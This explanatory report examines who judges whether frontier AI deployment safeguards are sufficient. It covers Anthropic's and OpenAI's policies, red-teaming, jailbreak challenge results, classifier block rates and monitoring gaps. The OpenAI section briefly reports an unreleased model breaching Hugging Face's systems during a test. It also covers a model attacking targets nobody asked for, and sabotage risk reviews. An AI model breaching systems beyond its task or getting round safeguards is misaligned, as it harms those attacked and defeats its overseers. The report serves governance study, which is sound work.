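# Who judges whether frontier deployment safeguards are sufficient

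## What a verdict on safeguards decides, and what makes it credible

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available. A handful of companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, build them and sell access to them. The knowledge that makes a model useful to a virologist or a network engineer can also help someone spread a pathogen or break into a network. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) recounts that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

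Deployment safeguards protect a released model against this kind of misuse. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests. They also add classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block what looks harmful. They may also check who is opening an account, monitor use over time, and ban people who repeatedly attempt misuse. In plans from October 2024 that remain on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) described four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring that reviews past conversations, and a rapid response to any new way around the other layers. Each layer is meant to catch some of what the previous one missed.

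A way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards is a jailbreak. Many jailbreaks work only now and then, or only for one sort of question. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets past the safeguards for most harmful requests in a domain such as biology, and developers fear it most, since one person can find it and thousands can copy it. To look for such holes before misusers do, companies and outside testers use red-teaming: they attack the safeguards as a misuser would. (A capability test is a different exercise. It measures what the model can do, often with the safeguards removed.)

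At some point somebody has to decide that the safeguards reduce a named risk enough to justify release. That decision is the sufficiency verdict.

### Why nobody can simply measure sufficiency

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that the safeguards of every system it had tested could be bypassed in some way, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. "Sufficient" therefore has to mean something less than perfect, and testing cannot determine how much less is acceptable.

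Safeguards are hard to judge partly because the attackers are unknown. A company can record that its red team needed forty hours to find a jailbreak, but it cannot know how many people will try after release, how skilled they will be or how long they will persist. The safeguards also change. Companies retrain classifiers and patch holes, sometimes daily, so the system that testers attacked in the spring may differ from the one people use in the autumn. Meanwhile, outsiders share new tricks, and the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* warns that both the methods of evasion and the number of people trying them will grow once a model is released.

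The most complete attempt to get from test results to a release decision shows how much else has to go in. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked with UK AISI on a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Their imaginary developer gives a red team a set of harmful requests and records how long each member takes to get them answered. It adds time for the accounts that real attackers would lose to bans. Then it feeds the result into a model of risk, which in simplified form is

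R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts to cause the harm in a year, D is the damage from each success, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The integral is the average chance of success across attackers. The developer calculates R for a world without the AI assistant and for a world with the assistant behind its safeguards. The difference is the risk the release adds.

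In this sum, safeguards count only as delay. Making r requests takes an attacker as long as it would on an unprotected model, plus the time spent jailbreaking. Attackers make the same progress more slowly, and more of them give up before they finish. The developer releases the model if the estimated risk falls below a threshold, T.

Red-teaming provides the estimate of the delay, but experts have to estimate a, D and f(t), and T is a choice about how much expected harm to tolerate. Two careful people could accept the same red-team result and reach opposite verdicts because one expects ten times as many attempts as the other. Clymer and colleagues also restrict their case to novices with less than $30,000, and they concede that it suits slow projects better than harms an attacker could cause with a few requests. They write that evaluations like theirs will be "highly uncertain in practice",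 but argue that an uncertain model is generally better than none. That seems right, provided that nobody treats the model's output as a measurement.

### What two companies wrote down

Company standards leave the same gap, in plainer language. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI committed not to deploy highly capable models until it had built safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. It defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but it did not quantify "sufficiently", so a reader cannot tell whether a one in a thousand chance of such harm would be acceptable. OpenAI listed the kinds of claim that could support a verdict: that users cannot get dangerous help out of the model, that monitors catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. It added that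 these examples were not "a definitive checklist". In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach, but by August the company was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic sorted its protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Under the ASL-3 Deployment Standard in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company had to show that its measures made it "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". Red-teaming had to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to "consistently" get seriously dangerous help. How persistent, how unlikely and how consistent are matters of judgment. In a footnote, Anthropic declined to set the number of hours, the testers' level of access or the pass mark for red-teaming.

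The footnote explains that a sensible pass mark depends on how good the monitoring is and how fast the company can respond to a jailbreak. A vulnerability matters less if the company fixes it within an hour than if it stays open for a month. A fixed number would also become outdated and encourage companies to design their safeguards around the test. But without one, an outsider can hardly ever show that a company has failed its own standard.

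Anthropic has since replaced that standard. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it promises to keep protections at least as strong, but says it cannot make guarantees in the face of "continually adaptive attackers". It also acknowledges that actors may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment and mitigation, and suggests that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate.

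### Five jobs and the bodies that do them

Because so much is left to judgment, it matters who judges the safeguards, and usually more than one party is involved. The work includes several tasks: setting the standard, gathering evidence (mostly by red-teaming), reviewing that evidence and recommending a course of action, making the decision, and later checking whether the safeguards still hold and whether the decision was sound. One body can do several of these. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic wrote the standard, tested against it and ruled on the result, while outsiders contributed evidence and comment.

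The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to have third parties collect evidence or assess what the developer has collected, and to let them criticise the final justification. The developer still makes the decision. A government tester may report a jailbreak, and the company may fix it and release the model, without the tester ever saying that the safeguards are sufficient. Such testing can still be very useful. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that British and American government testing has found problems that developers then addressed before release. But a press release can easily blur the difference between testing a model and approving it.

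These are the bodies that appear in the cases:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is the executive responsible for carrying out the company's policy and, together with the chief executive, makes the final decision.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) consists of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, who have power to elect members of its board.
- OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is an internal group of safety leaders that reviews safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides.
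- The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees those decisions.
- UK AISI tests models by agreement with their developers; its mission, as it put it in AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe the models are.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the American government and belongs to NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency.
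- The US government also acted as a judge in its own right in 2026, when it rejected Anthropic's verdict on a model called Claude Fable 5.
- FAR.AI, a research organisation, compares companies' safeguards against a minimal standard; passing it "does not guarantee a secure model", warn Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*.
- Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who have working access inside a company under agreed terms.

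### Independence, access and disclosure

Think of a family about to buy a house, relying on a surveyor's word that it is sound.

A judge is independent to the extent that the party being judged does not control the judge's appointment, pay or future prospects. A house surveyor who is chosen and paid by the seller, and who hopes to survey the seller's other houses, has a reason to understate the damp. Brundage and colleagues point to the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors who draw most of their revenue from a few large clients. They draw a similar lesson from the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, where the manufacturer did too much of its own certifying. For AI safeguards, Clymer and colleagues propose that red-teamers hold no shares in the company and receive large sums for breaking through. Anthropic's 2026 policy bars the people who review its risk reports from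 having a financial interest in the company, or family or romantic ties to anyone there.

Access is what a judge may see and use. Even an honest judge will miss flaws they have no way to examine. Someone judging an AI system's safeguards may need access to the model, the safeguards themselves, internal documents and staff, as well as a good deal of time. Brundage and colleagues reported at the end of 2025 that most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. They also note that a company's own staff can see a great deal but lack credibility, while outsiders may be credible but see too little.

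Disclosure covers how much of the verdict, its evidence and any dissent becomes public, and who controls that. A house seller, for example, might pass on only the words "generally in good order" from a surveyor's forty-page report. In AI, according to Brundage and colleagues, outside evaluators generally work under confidential contracts, and developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. Some secrecy is legitimate, because a detailed account of a weakness in the safeguards could help people exploit it. It is harder to settle who decides what is too dangerous to publish. Anthropic's 2026 policy has outside reviewers comment publicly on whether the company's redactions were reasonable, so at least someone outside the company sees what was removed.

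### How much an approval should change a reader's mind

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why these three properties matter. Suppose that, before hearing any verdict, a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that a model's safeguards are sufficient. Judge A approves 98% of sufficient safeguards and 70% of insufficient ones. Judge B is stricter and approves 90% of sufficient safeguards and 20% of insufficient ones. Out of 1,000 such releases, 600 have sufficient safeguards and 400 do not.

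| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient safeguards approved (of 600) | 588 | 540 |
| Insufficient safeguards approved (of 400) | 280 | 80 |
| Total approvals | 868 | 620 |
| Share of approvals that are correct | about 68% | about 87% |

Judge A's approval raises the reader's confidence that the safeguards are good only from 60% to about 68%, while Judge B's raises it to about 87%. An approval is informative only if the judge would have refused bad safeguards, and Judge A approves 70% of them. The reader's confidence would still be about 68% if A approved 100% of good safeguards instead of 98%, but it would rise to about 81% if A approved 35% of bad ones instead of 70%.

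Judge B is stricter and turns away 60 sound releases, while Judge A turns away 12. Much of the harm falls on the company as delays and lost sales, so a company that can choose its own judge has a reason to prefer A.

Judge A's 70% could come from reluctance to say no or from inability to see what is wrong. Independence helps with the first problem and access with the second, so an independent judge without access can have the same poor record as a well-informed judge paid by the developer. Publishing verdicts lets outsiders estimate how reliable a judge is, especially from what happened when the evidence was bad, though it does not by itself make the verdicts more accurate. In practice, nobody knows the two error rates. Even a year without incidents after release proves little, because perhaps no serious attacker tried to get past the safeguards.

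How much a second approval adds depends on whether the two judges make their mistakes independently. If they do, and the second judge has B's error rates, its approval raises the reader's confidence from 87% to about 97%. If the second judge has only read the test results that the first one gathered, both will tend to miss the same flaw, and the second approval adds much less.

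## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and the safeguards of Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model with its ASL-3 protections. The company's policy required its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), Jared Kaplan, to decide whether those protections were good enough. Anthropic published an edited version of the report they had to rule on, so outsiders can follow much of the reasoning.

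### The procedure in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on May 14 and laid down how the company would reach a verdict:

1. Staff compile a Safeguards Report, which describes the protections, argues that they meet the standard and recommends what to do.
2. Internal teams that know the work comment on the report, and so do outside experts.
3. The chief executive and the RSO decide whether the safeguards meet the standard.
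4. If they decide to go ahead, they first share the decision, the report and the feedback with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).
5. The company re-examines and re-approves the safeguards at least once a year.

For the second step, Anthropic wrote that it would generally collect feedback "to inform future refinements to our methodology", so the comments could arrive after the decision. The two executives would "likely" ask for comments first, but only on high-stakes issues. The board and the trust received information but had no vote. A director who disagreed with the decision would have had to object between the notice and the release, and the policy set no minimum time between the two.

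Staff could report suspected breaches anonymously to the RSO, or to the board if the report concerned the RSO's own conduct. Anthropic also promised to hire an outside firm about once a year to check whether it had followed its procedures, though not whether its conclusions were right. All of this was voluntary. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an essay from the time of the release, pointed out that the United States had no binding rules for frontier AI.

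### Protection without proof of need

The policy called for ASL-3 protections once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this. The earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold not to need them, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), but it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. The company therefore decided to apply the protections to its next most advanced model whether or not that model reached the threshold. It wanted to have the safeguards ready before it needed them and to gain practice in running them.

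Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tests, and some outside red-teamers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic went ahead with the stronger protections while it kept testing, and said it might return to the weaker ones if Opus 4 turned out not to need the stronger ones.

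Anthropic called this a precaution, but its policy left it little choice. To stay on the lower standard, Anthropic had to show that a model was safely below the threshold. If it could not, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. That seems the right place for the burden of proof, because uncertainty then leads to more protection. But it leaves any judgment that the safeguards are sufficient incomplete, because nobody can say how much risk they have to remove without knowing how much help the unprotected model gives.

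### What "robust" came to mean

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets the standard's requirement that the company be "robust" against misuse as a requirement to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. It rejects stricter readings that would require the company to guard against unlikely paths too or stop every attack. The report argues that Anthropic's policy calls for "proportional" measures, and that the requirements for monitoring and quick repairs already imply that some defences will fail.

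This argument is reasonable, since no known safeguard stops every attack. But Anthropic, the company being judged, chose the interpretation, and the RSO's duties included settling such questions.

Anthropic had in mind a novice attacker who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It developed this profile with help from the consultancy Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and a workshop held by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Such an attacker would need what Anthropic called a "highly effective universal jailbreak", one that still yields detailed, accurate answers. On this view, a trick that extracts a single fact or a garbled protocol would not defeat the safeguards.

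Anthropic set aside attackers who might get a useful plan in one short session and then carry it out without the model. It thought such attackers were less likely, but acknowledged that it was not confident of this and that its protection against them was weaker. The verdict that the safeguards are sufficient therefore depends on a judgment about how amateurs would build weapons, which red-teaming the software cannot check.

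### The evidence

The main new protection was what Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers. To build them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that sorted uses into prohibited, sensitive but possibly acceptable, and plainly harmless, then generated artificial examples of each and trained language models to tell them apart. At release the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also concerned chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic backed these up with the slower monitoring and the access controls it had planned in 2024, and with contractors who watched forums and black markets for jailbreaks.

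The biggest red-teaming exercise was a public challenge against an earlier version of the classifiers, in which participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four did so on all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. They also had a grader that rated each answer, which a real attacker would lack. In a previous study, 405 invited red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's.

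These results are strong, but they come from a different system. The public challenge was about chemical weapons, whereas the deployed classifiers guarded against biological ones. The deployed classifiers were also smaller, and Anthropic had aimed for fewer false alarms. It warned that they might be less robust than the ones people had attacked.

Anthropic also ran automated tests on the release candidate. It took 25 harmful biology questions and disguised them with known jailbreak techniques to make about 10,000 examples, of which the release candidate blocked 99.7%. The release candidate also blocked 98.3% of a collection of attacks that had worked in bug-bounty testing of an early system, compared with 93.1% for the version that had been through the thousands of hours of red-teaming. It blocked only 64.6% and 72.3% of two public sets of questions about dangerous biology, but Anthropic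 did not expect it to block everything in those sets because they leave out the most hazardous material. The high scores against old attacks are good evidence that Anthropic had fixed known weaknesses, but weaker evidence of how the safeguards would handle new attacks.

To find new jailbreaks, Anthropic relied partly on a bug bounty. It paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic calculated that the top prize equaled $520 an hour for someone who needed 50 hours. Before launching Claude Opus 4, the company ran the bounty on Sonnet 3.7 with the new classifiers guarding it. The bounty and other red-teaming found what Anthropic called "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", and the company said it had found effective fixes. British and American government testers have also attacked Anthropic's classifiers.

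Anthropic also tested whether a successful jailbreak would help anyone. It recruited 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology and gave them up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had the protected model plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The group with the jailbreak did no better than the group with only the internet, while the group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both.

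This is the most interesting test in the report because it measures what an attacker ends up with. But with only eight people in a group, it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak, and Anthropic cautioned against assuming that the result holds for other jailbreaks.

The scores from the public challenge are less comforting. Averaged over the eight questions, the jailbroken answers earned about 69% as many points as the unprotected model's answers, and on one question they scored slightly higher (4.8 against 4.4). Anthropic nevertheless described the unprotected model's answers as "consistently much higher" in quality. The red-teamers probably could have scored higher, since most moved on once they reached the pass mark, as Anthropic noted.

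Only one figure in the report comes close to defining "sufficient" numerically. Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less", which is at most 73 days a year. The severity would depend on how those days were distributed. A novice who needs months of steady help would struggle if they were scattered, but ten weeks in a row might be enough.

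The case therefore depends heavily on quick repairs. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of past attacks and cut the success rate of later ones from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, but deploying it could take days. The new classifier also raised the false alarm rate on one set of biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

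### What stayed inside the company

Anthropic kept the details of its threat models internal, saying it did not want to make attempted misuse more likely. It also withheld its account of how the protections worked on other companies' platforms, for confidentiality reasons. The public version of the Safeguards Report doesn't give the exact number of jailbreaks found by the bounty and later red-teaming. It also leaves out the internal and outside feedback, so readers cannot tell whether anyone argued against the release. Secrecy about routes to a biological weapon is easy to defend, but it is less clear how a summary of any objections would help an attacker.

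A more serious omission came to light a year later. In 2025, Anthropic had written that a period when the classifiers were down and the model answered harmful requests would be somewhat worse than a universal jailbreak in circulation, but that it expected such events to be rare. It had promised to test its safeguards for consistency across products. It had also said that if the company learned of a change that undermined its case, the RSO would investigate and act within 30 days.

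Yet *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. The gap affected contractors, a narrower group than the public. But red-team results for a classifier don't show that a platform is protected if the classifier isn't running there. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in its August 2026 Risk Report and downgraded the verdict it had given in February.

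### Who the officer is, and who can overrule him

Two of Anthropic's founders have held the post of Responsible Scaling Officer in recent years. Kaplan took over from Sam McCandlish, the chief technology officer, according to AI Productivity, and NeuronFeed's *Jared Kaplan* dates his tenure from October 2024. He is also Anthropic's chief science officer, and he used that title when he addressed the US Senate in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Kaplan, 2023). NeuronFeed credits him with co-developing Constitutional AI, which Anthropic's policy names as one way of training models to refuse harmful requests, so he was partly judging protections he had helped to invent.

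That background gives him excellent access. Few outsiders could understand the model as well as he does, and nobody could easily keep test results from him. But he has little independence, because he co-founded the company whose release a refusal would delay.

Anthropic gave the release decision to Amodei, the chief executive, and the RSO together, and listed approval of deployments among the RSO's duties. Read literally, the policy requires both of them to approve a release, but it has no rule for what happens if they disagree. The RSO's veto is weaker because the RSO works for the chief executive, and the policy gives the RSO, whom it describes as "a designated member of staff", no special protection against dismissal. The same two executives proposed changes to the policy, which the board had to approve in consultation with the LTBT.

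### Risk Reports and the trust's new powers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on February 24, 2026 and replaced most of this system. Under the old policy, the company had promised to restrict deployment if it could not show that its safeguards met the standard. Anthropic now argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It turned its more demanding safety requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. It also replaced Safeguards Reports with Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models and explain whether the benefits justify it.

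Four revisions followed within five months. The table compares the May 2025 procedure with the one in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Document under judgment | Safeguards Report on each required standard | Risk Report every three to six months |
| Who decides | Chief executive and RSO | Chief executive and RSO |
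| When the board and the LTBT learn of the decision | Before the company goes ahead | Promptly after approval of the Risk Report |
| When the board and the LTBT must approve | Never | When the case depends heavily on comparison with rivals' models |
| Outside review of the conclusions | At the company's discretion | In narrow conditions, or at the LTBT's request |
| Staff access | A subset sees a minimally redacted report | At least 200 people see the full report |

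The same people still decide whether safeguards are sufficient, but their judgment is less closely tied to each release. A Risk Report no longer has to accompany each new model, although Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it deploys one significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. The board and the trust gained a vote only when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger because other companies' models are dangerous too.

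Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions. Anthropic defines such a model as one that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that comes with a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. A model could be very useful to someone building a biological weapon long before it met either criterion. These conditions alone would therefore allow Anthropic to publish a heavily redacted verdict on biological safeguards without outside review.

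Version 3.2, of April 29, partly closed this gap. It gave the LTBT the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. The review can be public or private and cover the whole report or a section. The reviewers receive the text within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. By then, the chief executive and the RSO have already approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the LTBT consider the report.

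Anthropic has become less dependent on outsiders for evidence about its safeguards. It built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bug bounties run against its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. In October, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reported that the system had met a goal set in February, to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty hunters combined. Anthropic graded this comparison itself. The system should improve the safeguards, but it also means that Anthropic gathers more of the evidence it uses to judge them.

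### What METR saw and disputed

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning more than once. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to commit serious sabotage on their own.

A later review, published in May by METR (2026), was openly critical. It examined one section of the February Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. The reviewers used unpublished material that Anthropic gave them and confidential information from earlier work.

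METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR judged the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research, and so add to the danger, well before fully automating it.

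METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of what had emerged since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended reading the original.

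This outside review was useful because the reviewer saw confidential material, found a counting error, and said publicly that the argument was inadequate. But it appeared about three months after the report, when Opus 4.6 was already in use, and it did not cover the safeguards against biological weapons. METR has since placed staff inside Anthropic.

### Grading its own homework

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund analysed the new policy for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, they wrote that Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework", because it still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses its redactions. They thought that dropping the promise to pause made the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They suggested that one easy remedy would be to require the board's approval before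 deploying any model above a certain level of capability.

Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the new policy more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old policy let it lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, similarly wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise its commitments, even if people came to see them as binding. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a halt. Williams and Freund preferred an open account of the risks to a promise that the company would not keep.

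The Risk Reports have given this defence some support. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies closely, had been sceptical of the reports, but after reading the August edition he said in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he had been wrong, because Anthropic had revealed a lot of information, some of it alarming, that it did not have to disclose. He added the condition that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Nobody can confirm that from the published text. An outside reviewer with the full report could do more to check it, so it matters a lot whether the LTBT uses its new right to send one in.

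The trust has no vote on an ordinary release, and its power is largely untested so far. In 2026, the US government, rather than the trust, rejected Anthropic's verdict on Claude Fable 5.

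## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the release of GPT-6 Astra

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes a recommendation and the chief executive decides, whereas at Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Officer shares the decision with the chief executive. The hardest case under OpenAI's arrangement came in the summer of 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity.

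### Advice without a veto

Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI may not release it without sufficient safeguards. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

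The procedure has six steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model and send the results to the SAG in a Capabilities Report.
2. The SAG decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the evidence is too thin, it can ask for a deeper study, such as red-teaming by experts or laboratory trials.
3. For a model above a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways in which severe harm could come about, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, the remaining risk and any notable limitations.
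4. The SAG can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose better ones or a more limited release.
5. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, makes the decision.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board may reverse it.

When the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) finds the safeguards insufficient, its job is to suggest what would make a release acceptable; it has no option to simply reject the release. Under the framework, it should keep its demands as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

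OpenAI's leadership appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and can reappoint them. It also appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Under the framework, the SAG cannot "filibuster", so the leadership can go ahead without it if the group is slow or divided. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) recommended that OpenAI remove the leadership's power to override the group. That would give the SAG more power but not much more independence, because the people who want to release the model would still choose who judges it. They could also decline to renew a difficult member after a year.

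OpenAI's board has more formal power than Anthropic's, because its directors can overturn a release, while Anthropic's had no vote on an ordinary one. But the framework does not require the committee to see the decision before a release, so the committee may have to recall a model that millions of people are already using.

Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation. The public gets less than employees do, though for major releases OpenAI promised to publish the scope of its testing, its reasoning for the decision and information about the safeguards, with redactions where necessary.

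The framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, because such a release already makes the world more dangerous and limits how much OpenAI's own protections can reduce the total risk. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. Public acknowledgement is the most useful of these conditions because outsiders can see whether OpenAI has met it. However, the SAG also counts competitors' models as part of the existing level of risk in every ordinary review, and the framework does not separately require OpenAI to announce how much difference that made.

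### A standard that did not yet exist

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company had strengthened the requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* disagreed, pointing out that "sufficiently minimizing the risk" would work equally well as the rule for any level of danger.

Astra tested that objection. OpenAI's framework included several pages of example safeguards for High models and ways to check them, but no such examples for Critical models. OpenAI had instead promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and it expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level.

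### Four weeks from warning to release

An unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI was still tightening security on its research systems when the first worrying results on Astra came in. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

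Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a fuller account. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run and a significant share of the work on Astra were still on hold. It now monitored every use of Astra with tools, which took roughly a fifth as much computing power as the use being monitored. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

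The large run restarted on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and announced that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development depends on how one reads the promise. The company stopped the work that failed its new requirements, but not all work on Astra. It could argue that the new requirements were the missing Critical standard, so work that met them could continue. That is a fair reading of a loosely written rule. The release is harder to reconcile with the expectation that a revised framework would come first. OpenAI said on August 18 that it would revise the framework, but it released Astra under the old one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28,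 describes a framework to codify the company's new training practices as still in progress.

OpenAI worked out which safeguards a Critical model needed in the same few weeks in which it judged whether Astra had them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) suggested that the bigger test would be whether the next framework made these emergency measures permanent requirements.

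The September 1 announcement also came two days before outsiders could examine most of the evidence behind the verdict. OpenAI said in the announcement that it was performing a new wave of red-teaming, and promised details of its safeguard tests in the system card, the document that a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks.

### The safeguards

OpenAI had to guard against malicious users getting Astra to build an attack, and against Astra attacking something nobody had asked it to attack. Only the first is misuse, but some of the protections cover both.

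OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added several classifiers. One kind reads patterns in the model's internal activity and pauses an answer that seems about to become harmful, while a separate check decides whether to block it. In another system, a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or hacking, and a slower reasoning model then judges the answer and can stop it. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky and can suspend or ban them.

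For the most sensitive work, OpenAI relies on knowing who the user is. Its Daybreak Blue programme gives vetted security professionals a more permissive version of Astra. With the ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that call for a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that shows how an attacker could use a flaw. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. Defenders need such programs to find out which flaws are urgent. But for these users, refusals no longer provide much of the protection against exploit-writing, so the case for release depends more on OpenAI's vetting and monitoring. OpenAI lists hijacked accounts of trusted users among the threats and requires individual members to turn on extra account security. Some limits remain even with Daybreak Blue, under which Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a wider set of advanced hacking requests.

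OpenAI discloses gaps in its monitoring for unauthorised actions. The monitoring runs while the model works, so harm can occur before it intervenes. For some requests through OpenAI's API, it can send an alert but cannot pause the conversation.

### Who tested what

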